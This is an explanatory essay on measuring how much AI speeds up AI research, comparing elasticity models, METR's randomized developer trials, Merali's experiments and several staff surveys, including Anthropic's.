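The general version, with L for labor, K for experiment compute and σ for the elasticity, is

R&D speed = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

With K = 1 and an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / (0.55/L + 0.45). As L grows, 0.55/L approaches zero and R&D speed approaches 1 / 0.45, or 2.22x.

| Elasticity | R&D speed at 4x labor | At 100x labor | With unlimited labor |
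|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.70x | 2.20x | 2.22x |
| 1 | 2.15x | 12.6x | No limit |
| 2 | 2.40x | 35x | No limit |

The elasticity matters less than the choice of exponent at 4x labor, but it matters a great deal at 100x. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's two-thirds share for algorithms, adding AI labor without more compute could never multiply the speed of overall progress by more than about 1.8.

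Estimates of the elasticity conflict. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and they examined how research compute per employee changed in response. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes.

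Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though a unit of compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, faster researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

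The data are too weak to decide between the two. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would still hold. If it changed, both could be wrong, especially the second, because fixing the ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of R&D compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources probably define research compute differently, but a ratio of nine to one is very far from one to three. Cunningham and colleagues, who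 include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on substitution inconclusive.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and takes the central value from an Epoch AI model of automation. This elasticity measures how well one research task can make up for another, and so how well AI workers can replace human ones. The paper leaves experiment compute out of its model, so the 0.61 can't be used to tell whether experiments are the bottleneck. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) does study compute and scientists. It starts from an elasticity of 1, as Greenblatt does, and then tests whether its results hold if scientists are harder to replace.

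The elasticity may also depend on which skills AI improves. AI Futures Project separates coding from "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less once a company is short of compute, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. Companies with abundant AI labor could also move to research that needs less compute, a shift that AI Futures Project leaves out of its model. Past data on human staff may therefore understate how much progress AI labor could get from a fixed supply of chips.

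### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment, in a post that is mainly Greenblatt's work. They ask how much progress would suffer if researchers were slower, rather than how much it would gain if they were faster. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
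|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Technical staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | All world-class |
| Algorithmic progress relative to NormalCorp | At most about a tenth | 1 | About 20x |

NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times faster than a person. The progress figures are Greenblatt's guesses. The comparison is meant to show that SlowCorp would get very little done, despite having as much compute as NormalCorp. If losing that much labor would be so damaging, then gaining a similar amount should be very helpful. Someone who expects only a small gain for AutomatedCorp has to explain why adding labor would matter so much less than losing it.

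The guess of 20x roughly matches Greenblatt's later formula. The post suggests that going from 4,000 to 200,000 staff multiplies labor by only about 3x, because large groups duplicate work and get in each other's way. Together with 50x speed, that makes about 150x labor. Raising 150 to the power of 0.55 gives 16x, before any allowance for better staff. But 150x is well outside the range for which Greenblatt trusts the formula.

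The steps could differ for several reasons. A week may be too short to get anything started, so SlowCorp could do worse than expected from its hours of labor. The best researchers may matter much more than the typical ones, in which case removing them hurts more than adding others helps. More basically, companies already balance their staff and compute. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would lose most of the wheat, but a farmer with a hundred times the water would gain little without more land. Similarly, in the complementary case in the previous table, with an elasticity of 0.5, 150 times less labor makes research 83 times slower, while 150 times more makes it only 2.2 times faster. AutomatedCorp's speedup could therefore be small even if SlowCorp would do very badly.

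Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the present balance isn't obviously special. Compute for machine learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and more compute has kept helping. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have as much compute. Speeding up to human pace would look to the aliens as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and the aliens would be wrong to assume that it would achieve little.

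Skeptics can answer the point about history by noting that the largest training runs grew along with research compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run may have hardly changed. If those experiments limit progress, the ten-million-fold increase is weak evidence about what happens when labor grows and the number of experiments doesn't. Some of SlowCorp's difficulty would also come from using methods that suit a company with far more researcher time per chip. A fairer comparison would give it years to develop its own methods, and the loss might then be smaller. The thought experiment is a good reason to doubt that compute alone determines the pace, but it gives little help in choosing between 5x and 20x.

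### What AI company researchers expected

People who run such experiments professionally also expect compute to be the main constraint, but they disagree about how much it would limit progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Each was asked to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills and 30 times the speed, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. This would increase cognitive labor 900-fold.

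| Researcher | Estimate | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5x; 2–2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10x; 2.5–3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3x; 5–10x |

Forethought summarizes the range as 2x to 20x. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar result if the extra copies are worth much less than the extra speed. A 30-fold increase in speed alone gives 4.7x overall progress, and adding the extra copies, with the slow corporation post's steep discount for extra staff, would raise this to about 8x. Counting the whole 900-fold increase as speed would give 28x, more than any of the five expected.

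Much of the disagreement was about how wasteful current experiments are. The first researcher thought that eliminating every bug would speed up the experimental part of a project by 30%, and that always using the smallest workable scale would add 5%. The third put the gains at 2x to 5x from eliminating bugs and 10x from using smaller scales. Smaller experiments can't always substitute for larger ones, because some methods help only large models. One interviewee cited training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. Another said that experiments at their company already had to wait for compute.

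The interviewers found only five people, all through their own professional networks, and they think the sample best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026, so none of the five had seen much automation of their own work.

In these interviews, both scenarios have the same compute on any given date, but the faster one reaches each milestone earlier, when less compute is available. Fitting ten years of progress into two means doing without the last eight years of compute growth. If compute triples every year, that means reaching the same capabilities with about 6,600 times less compute. These multipliers already account for this difference, and would probably be higher if both scenarios had equal compute at each milestone.

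### The compute that AI workers use

AI researchers need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. Forethought avoids this tradeoff by giving the AI copies their own extra compute. Greenblatt and Lifland include it, and assume that AutomatedCorp spends a fifth of its compute on running its AI researchers. The company's 200,000 copies, running at 50 times human speed, do as much thinking as 10 million people. At a fifth of an H100 per human equivalent, they use 2 million of the company's 10 million chips.

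Without AI, the baseline company would use all its chips for experiments and training. Under Greenblatt's exponents, giving up a fifth of experiment compute slows research by about 10%, and giving up half slows it by 27%. A company with 4x labor acceleration and half its former experiment compute would speed up its research by about 1.57x instead of 2.15x. It could lose 82% of its experiment compute before the gain from AI disappeared. Reporting 2.15x in such a case means comparing the company with a version without AI that has fewer chips for experiments and training than it would really have.

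Nobody outside the companies knows how large this correction is. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of R&D spending goes to running AI for research.

Chip supply also limits what automation can achieve. In Tadepalli's model, total research capacity can never exceed the human staff plus the available AI labor, measured in human-researcher equivalents. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for AI labor worth another 1,000. Once AI can do half of all research tasks, capacity reaches 2,000, or 2x. Raising that share to 90% adds nothing, because the same amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks.

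More efficient AI raises that limit. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by about 2.5x a year, which would turn the 1,000 AI workers into 2,500 without any new chips. Capacity could then reach 3,500, or 3.5x. A baseline with fixed compute therefore still allows the AI workforce to grow quickly, even if the number of experiments stays the same.

### Progress per dollar

Holding the research budget fixed, instead of compute, accounts for the cost of AI, because the comparison laboratory without AI could have spent the same money on staff or experiments. If a laboratory spends 20% more to run AI agents and makes 1.5 times as much research progress, it makes 1.25 times as much progress per dollar.

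*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds a model on this basis. A research team divides a fixed budget between people and machines (AI as well as equipment such as microscopes) to make the fastest progress. The result depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

In his main example, machines account for a third of spending and the bottlenecks are fairly strong (an elasticity of 0.5). If the machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks, research speeds up by only 2.25x. If AI can do only half of those tasks, the limit is 1.44x. The limit rises to 4x if the machines also take over a quarter of the human tasks, and to 225x if they take over 90%. An AI system that is adequate at nearly everything may therefore speed up research more than one that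 is brilliant at a few tasks.

The 2.25x figure shows how much the choice between a fixed budget and fixed inputs can matter. With the same human staff, infinitely productive machines would make research 1.5x faster. The machines would also cost almost nothing to use, so the team could spend the freed third of its budget on people. It would then have 1.5 times as much human labor, which would make research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25x faster overall.

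Jones bases the strength of the bottlenecks partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study looked at differences among the people on a team, not among their machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI. His model also assumes that the team can buy as much labor and equipment as it wants at current prices. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary laboratory but less so for a leading AI company, which Greenblatt and Lifland say effectively can't pay more to get faster or much better employees. If such a company can't turn its savings into more research labor, its speedup in Jones's example stays closer to 1.5x than to 2.25x.

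## Experiments in which some work is done without AI

The comparison cases described so far rest on assumptions, but a randomized controlled trial lets researchers observe a no-AI baseline directly on a smaller scale. Participants list real tasks in advance, the researchers randomly choose the tasks for which AI is allowed, and they compare how long tasks take with and without it.

When tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, the same people do both kinds, so hiring and dismissals can't distort the comparison. Participants also choose the tasks before they learn whether they may use AI, so neither condition gets tasks that suit it better. The result measures how much individuals speed up on tasks, not how much a whole laboratory speeds up. The baseline is also a person working briefly without AI, not a world without it, since the participants' colleagues may still use AI.

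### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. The tasks took about two hours each and were mostly bug fixes and new features that the developers wanted to work on anyway.

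Developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, they could still use search engines, some of which run on AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Nobody had expected this.

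| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI | As a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64x |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The raw averages differ even more, by 34%. But judging by the developers' own forecasts, the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that.

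The developers were free to ignore AI, so it probably slowed them down because they overestimated how much it helped and used it too much. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and spent time checking and repairing the code. The baseline was also unusually strong, because the developers knew their projects very well. AI seemed to slow them down more on familiar kinds of work, while one developer said a task with an unfamiliar tool would have taken three more hours without AI. The same AI could therefore have a multiplier below 1x for an expert and well above 1x for a newcomer, because the newcomer is slower without it.

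Strictly, the trial compared allowing AI use with banning it. In the screen recordings that METR labeled, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 tasks where it was banned. Neither seems to have happened often enough to explain the slowdown. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers completed most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before AI agents became common in this kind of work.

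### Old tasks, new tasks and value

A trial also needs a list of tasks, and the choice of tasks can matter more than the quality of the measurements. Suppose that before AI, a researcher spends 30 hours a week on core analysis and 10 hours building dashboards. AI then makes the analysis 1.2x faster and the dashboards 10x faster, but the researcher still spends the same number of hours on each.

| Work | Old week, without AI | Old week's work, with AI | New week, with AI | New week's work, without AI |
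|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core analysis | 30 hours | 25 hours | 30 hours | 36 hours |
| Dashboards | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 26 hours | 40 hours | 136 hours |

With AI, the old week's work goes 40 / 26 = 1.54x faster, and the new week's work goes 136 / 40 = 3.4x faster. Both figures are for the same tools and a no-AI baseline, and both are correct measures of how much time AI saves.

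Cunningham and Whitfill compare the two lists to price indices. The old list corresponds to a Laspeyres index, which uses the earlier year's shopping basket, and the new list to a Paasche index, which uses the later year's. The old list understates the benefit of AI because it leaves out the gain from moving time toward work that AI has made faster. The new list overstates the benefit because it counts ten times as many dashboards at the full time each would have taken without AI, and the researcher was never willing to spend that much time on them.

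The gain in value lies between 1.54x and 3.4x if the researcher divides the week to produce the most value and knows how much AI speeds up each task, and if doubling every kind of work doubles its total value. If the researcher would choose the same 30 and 10 hours however fast AI made either task, the value of the work is multiplied by 1.2^0.75 × 10^0.25, or about 2.04. The exponents are each task's share of the week.

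The gain can fall outside this range if the researcher builds dashboards out of habit or for fun. If nobody has any use for the extra dashboards, only the 1.2x increase in useful analysis adds value, so value has grown by at most 1.2x, which is less than either time figure. METR notes that the usual order can reverse, for example when people spend time on AI now because they expect the practice to be useful later.

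The gap widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. In METR's example of documents and pull requests, doubling the speed of pull requests gave time figures of 1.33x for the old tasks and 1.5x for the new ones. If a pull request instead takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the figures are 1.67x and 3x, and the value gain is 2.24x. In the extreme case, people take up what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they would never have done without AI. Cunningham and Whitfill mention that one of them began making personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app saves months compared with writing it by hand, but he had barely written any before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

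Time savings on tasks people chose to give to AI are a poor guide to AI's value. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 to estimate that tasks done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went about 1.5x to 13x faster. It treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, which it expected to be substantially lower.

A fixed list of old tasks can have a similar problem if its categories are broad. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took their categories of work from a list that predates AI, but took the time savings, about 80%, from tasks people brought to Claude. A translator may bring only the easy paragraphs, in which case applying the time saved on those paragraphs to all translation work would overstate the benefit.

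The task list in METR's trials probably falls somewhere between the old and new tasks, as METR acknowledges, because developers choose tasks knowing that each has an even chance of being assigned to be done without AI. A task might take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, and be worth five hours of the developer's time. It is worth doing with AI, but in the trial it would take 11 hours on average, so a sensible developer would leave it out. This mattered little in early 2025, when METR saw no sign that developers were changing their tasks because of AI, so the trial's time figure was probably also close to a value figure.

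### The follow-up of late 2025

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents. Ten developers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, and METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | As a multiplier |
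|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Neither later estimate rules out zero effect. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but based this partly on conversations with participants. It called the trial's own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, because the part of the experiment without AI had stopped working properly.

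### How the baseline without AI decays

By the second trial, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to stay away, so the trial lost the people with the largest speedups. Becker and colleagues had considered this possibility in the first trial. Nobody had raised it during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they would probably not take part again for this reason. The pay cut in the second trial probably made the problem worse.

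Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The missing tasks are the ones with the largest speedups, so leaving them out also lowers the estimate.

Some people were less likely to finish tasks they had submitted if the coin flip forbade AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining work without AI looks quicker than it should, which again makes AI look less useful. This hardly happened in the first trial, where developers left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. Developers who finished all their tasks were 21% slower with AI, which is close to the main result.

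Coding agents also made it difficult to record time. A developer may start an agent on one task and do something unrelated while it runs. If the developer counts the whole period toward the agent's task, AI looks slower than it is.

Lost practice has the opposite effect. Becker and colleagues warn that people who use AI for a long time may get worse at programming without it. A later trial would then find a larger speedup because the baseline had become slower, even if nobody worked faster with AI. They did not measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

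To illustrate these effects, suppose a trial tries to measure the speedup for the researcher with the dashboards on the old week's work. The true speedup is 1.54x.

| What goes wrong | Recorded time with AI | Recorded time without AI | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 hours | 40 hours | 1.54x |
| The researcher withholds the dashboards | 25 hours | 30 hours | 1.2x |
| The researcher counts four hours of unrelated work while agents run | 30 hours | 40 hours | 1.33x |
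| The researcher is out of practice, so unaided analysis takes 36 hours instead of 30 | 26 hours | 46 hours | 1.77x |

Whether lost practice counts as an error depends on what the multiplier is meant to measure. If the researcher lost access to AI tomorrow, the old week's work would take 46 hours, so 1.77x correctly describes how much the work now depends on AI. But it overstates how much faster the work goes than it would have if AI had never existed. A no-AI baseline can mean either losing AI now or never having had it, and the difference between the two grows the longer people use AI.

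METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the real speedup for these developers, but that only a minority of developers and tasks seemed to be missing, which limits the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a forum post, estimates how large the bias could be. It starts from an overall speedup of about 6%, adjusts for the tasks and developers that may be missing, and reaches about 20%. The author deliberately chose values that favor a high speedup and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but the figure is still well below the 2x that people commonly report in surveys.

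But the reanalysis can only extrapolate from the tasks that developers submitted. If nobody submits a 20-hour task that AI does in two hours, the data contain no example of a 10x speedup. This problem gets worse as tools improve. If our researcher always withholds the dashboards and AI gets no better at analysis, the speedup measured in yearly trials would stay at 1.2x, however much AI sped up work on the dashboards.

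### METR's change of design

In response, METR looked for other designs, each with a drawback. A shorter and more intense experiment, perhaps with higher pay, would keep the no-AI baseline and make people more likely to follow the rules. But the cost grows with the speedup. At $50 an hour, the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $100 with AI and $1,000 without. At the original rate of $150 an hour, doing it without AI would cost $3,000.

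METR could also assign everyone the same tasks, so that nobody could withhold the ones that AI does best. But the speedup would then depend on whether the researchers picked analysis or dashboards. METR could instead have each developer use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers couldn't then hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them by hand, but even fewer people would agree to a period entirely without AI. This design would also need more participants to detect the same effect, because developers differ so much from one another.

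METR's remaining options were questionnaires (such as its early 2026 survey), records of how people use AI in ordinary work, and tests of what AI agents can do alone. These don't require anyone to work without AI, so they can't measure the no-AI baseline. Kwa later wrote that developers' preference for AI had become strong enough to rule out a randomized trial of its effect.

### A newer model against an older one

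A trial with a rolling baseline would avoid much of this difficulty, because everyone could use AI. Developers would list their tasks, and experimenters would randomly assign each one to this year's model or last year's, with the same software around it. Fewer people would refuse to take part, and it wouldn't matter how well they worked without AI. Developers might still withhold tasks that only the new model does well. They might also have forgotten how to get good results from the old model, which would exaggerate the improvement.

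METR's two trials allow a rough, indirect comparison of this kind. Dividing the returning developers' 1.22x by the first trial's 0.84x suggests that the newer tools made them about 1.45x faster than the older ones did. If the two estimates are independent, the uncertainty runs from about 1.05x to 2x. The division also assumes that the baseline stayed the same, but the tasks differed and only ten of the original 16 developers returned. The 1.45x is too high if those developers had become slower without AI, and too low if they withheld the tasks best suited to AI.

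The closest direct test comes from professions other than AI research. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a task from their field, such as analyzing a statistical test or revising a report, and randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or none. Merali reports that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%, which corresponds to a rolling multiplier of about 1.09x.

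However, that figure reflects the difference between having a model and having none, as well as differences between newer and older models, because the analysis includes the people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Suppose every model had appeared 20 months after that and cut task time by the same 10%. This method would find a gain of about 6% a year, even though no model was better than another. The concern is realistic because having any model reduced the average time by roughly 9%, although that difference could be due to chance.

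Merali also compared models among AI users only, which is closer to a true rolling baseline. A model trained with ten times as much compute cut task time by about 6%. At the rate training compute was growing, this implies a multiplier of about 1.05x a year from compute alone. The uncertainty range is about 0.96x to 1.15x, so the data are consistent with no improvement. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports a larger effect from an earlier experiment with 300 translators. Ten times as much compute made them finish 12.3% faster, and less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones. As in METR's first trial, the result depends on the people in the comparison case as well as their tools.

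In the trial of consultants, analysts and managers, the multiplier also depended heavily on the choice of average. Before statistical adjustments, people with AI took about 6% less time on average, a 1.07x speedup. But their average base earnings per minute were 1.5x those of people without AI. Both figures measure speed, because base pay was the same for every acceptable task, but averaging earnings per minute gives much more weight to people who finished very quickly.

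People in that trial didn't do better work with better models, at least on the tasks that needed only analysis and writing. When the models did these tasks alone, ten times as much training compute raised their grade by about half a point out of seven, and the best scored above 6. People working with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger models' drafts worse. The participants had only a text chatbot and tasks of under an hour, so AI researchers with coding agents may gain more from a new model. Still, a rolling multiplier for people can stay near 1x while the models improve a great deal.

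## Surveys that ask researchers to imagine working without AI

When people refuse to work without AI, researchers can still ask them to imagine doing so. Surveys cost little, and a company can run them among the staff whose speedup matters most for AI progress. But respondents have to make up the baseline from a few words in the question, and they may imagine quite different baselines for "zero AI assistance", "before" and "AI up to 2022". Some may also estimate their own speed, while others estimate the value of their work or the progress of the whole company.

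### One survey and three figures

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed four frontier AI researchers in late 2024. One optional question was "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" The comparison case allowed AI systems up to 2022. Lifland has cited the median as 1.15x, but a forum discussion of the survey used 1.2x and the scenario's website showed 1.05x. Research that takes a year in the comparison case would take about 49.5 weeks at 1.05x and about 43 weeks at 1.2x.

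Lifland gave several reasons for the lower figure. He thought researchers tend to underestimate the gap between a labor speedup and the smaller progress speedup it produces, especially when nobody talks the question through with them. Judging by their other answers, at least two of the four respondents hadn't understood the difference. The survey and the website also used slightly different baseline years. He and his colleagues also gave weight to their own views, because they had thought about the question longer than the respondents. He wasn't sure exactly how they had arrived at 1.05x, but guessed that it was mostly an independent estimate, with the survey as a rough check. In another comment, he put his own best guess at about 1.1x.

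A commenter worried that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after seeing the answers could hide an important signal. They asked whether a different question would need no correction, or whether the correction could be set in advance. Their first guess was that converting a labor speedup into a progress speedup would remove at most half of the gain, leaving at least 1.1x.

Lifland replied that the right comparison is how many times 1.05x has to compound to reach 1.2x, which is about 3.7 times. Equivalently, the correction raises 1.2 to the power of 0.27. If all the respondents had answered about labor, Greenblatt's later formula would turn 1.2x into 1.11x with his central exponent and 1.06x with his low one. Getting down to 1.05x therefore requires either a severe shortage of compute or a further reduction for Lifland's other reasons. As the commenter pointed out, respondents may also have made part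 of the correction themselves, in which case applying it in full would count that part twice.

The correction probably goes in the right direction, but four answers are too few to show how large it should be. The correction would be easier to check if the authors had asked only about labor and published their conversion separately. Lifland said he would adjust answers less if respondents explained their reasoning and showed they understood the distinction. He also predicted that people outside the frontier companies would report higher speedups, because their work depends less on compute and more often involves new projects or needs less expertise.

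### Months, copies and value

METR's February to April 2026 survey mostly reached people of that second kind. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about value in three ways and about speed in one way, and each wording implies a slightly different comparison.

| What respondents estimated | Comparison case | Closest quantity |
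|---|---|---|
| Months needed without AI to match the value of last month's work | The same person, working for longer | Serial labor acceleration, for one person |
| Copies of themselves without AI that their team would need in their place | Several people with the same skills | Parallel labor acceleration, for one person |
| Fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | The same person, in the same time | One divided by the months answer |
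| Time their tasks would have taken without AI | The same tasks, done without AI | Task speedup |

The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median for speed was 3x. METR had expected a wider gap, because a single low-value task can inflate the speed figure. If an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the speedup is 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9x.

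Answers to the three value questions didn't fit together as expected. Someone who would produce half as much value in a month without AI should need about two months to produce all of it, but answers to the fraction and months questions differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because several people have to coordinate, but it found no clear sign of this. Respondents may have had a general sense of how much AI helped and given similar numbers whatever the question, in which case the careful wording had less effect than METR hoped.

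Most respondents gave at least moderately consistent answers. METR removed only 10 of the original 359 for unreliable answers, although just a third of respondents had no warning signs. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time. The median for speed is less robust than most of the results because it can change depending on how strict the filter is.

METR then looked closely at seven people who had put their value gain at 10x or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The last two gave too little information to judge. These cases suggest that the mean of such a survey is unreliable,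 because a few extreme answers can raise it a lot while hardly changing the median.

The sample wasn't representative. METR recruited through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, while the response rate among METR staff and their networks was much higher. About 70% of respondents were paid an average of $200. People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains, so a survey that attracts enthusiasts will probably produce a higher median.

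METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about its earlier findings on overestimates and lowered their answers, making them more accurate. But they may also have corrected too far, do different work, or have fewer chances to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. Under any of these explanations, two groups can answer the same question and report different speedups for reasons that may have little to do with the tools.

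### Last year's tools as the comparison

In METR's series, the median value uplift over no AI is 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The gain over the previous year's tools falls from 1.54x in 2026 to 1.25x in 2027. To keep it at 1.54x, the 2027 forecast would have to be about 3.1x.

A ratio of medians is only a rough measure of the typical person's gain, because the person in the middle can change from one date to the next. In this invented example, the medians match METR's, but the typical person's gain is much smaller than their ratio.

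| Respondent | March 2025 | March 2026 | That person's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1x | 2.0x | 1.82x |
| B | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.08x |
| C | 3.0x | 3.3x | 1.10x |
| Median | 1.3x | 2.0x | 1.10x |

Dividing the medians gives 1.54x, but the median of the individual gains is 1.1x. METR has every respondent's answers, so it could calculate the second figure directly.

If people overstate AI's help by the same factor at both dates, the error cancels in a rolling figure, which divides one answer by the other, but remains in a no-AI figure. But here one answer comes from present experience, one from memory and one from a forecast, so the errors may well differ. METR notes that the remembered 1.3x agrees with what the developers in its early-2025 trial believed about their speed. Those developers were actually slower with AI. If 1.3x is similarly too high and 2x is about right, the yearly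 gain was larger than 1.54x.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times, with different questions and very different samples. Its 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* asked, "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" The lowest answer was "I get less done than before", and the others ranged from no significant change to getting over 100% more done in the same time. "Before" most naturally means before the person used Claude. But the survey had just asked about productivity 12 months earlier, so some respondents may have compared themselves with the previous year. Either way, people who had become better at their jobs could have credited Claude with some of the improvement.

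Employees reported a productivity gain of about 50%, or 1.5x. This was two to three times the gain they reported for a year earlier, but if that earlier gain was between 17% and 25%, total productivity rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3 over the year. The top answer category was open-ended, so a person who got slightly more than twice as much done would have given the same answer as one who got five times as much done.

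On the same form, employees said that about 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Claude was involved in about 60% of all work, so roughly 16% of the total was extra work. The 1.5x stands if this extra work was worth as much as the rest, but falls to about 1.26x if employees counted it at full value and it was actually worth nothing. The survey's answers are compatible with anything in between.

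Since then, Anthropic has mainly published staff surveys in its system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany its models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an internal survey that had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR. The survey in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents, who estimated productivity gains between 30% and 700%. The median was 2x and the mean was 2.52x. If only one person answered 700%, leaving out that answer would lower the mean to about 2.15x.

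In that survey, Anthropic cared most about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that this could mean anything from 0% to 49%. Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic then contacted each of them individually, and four agreed that the chance was below 50%, while one never answered directly.

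METR had other complaints about the wording. Anthropic told respondents that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for chances below 1%. These complaints concern the question about replacing a researcher. Answers to the productivity question may instead have been too high, since people who have just seen AI finish a task quickly tend to be impressed.

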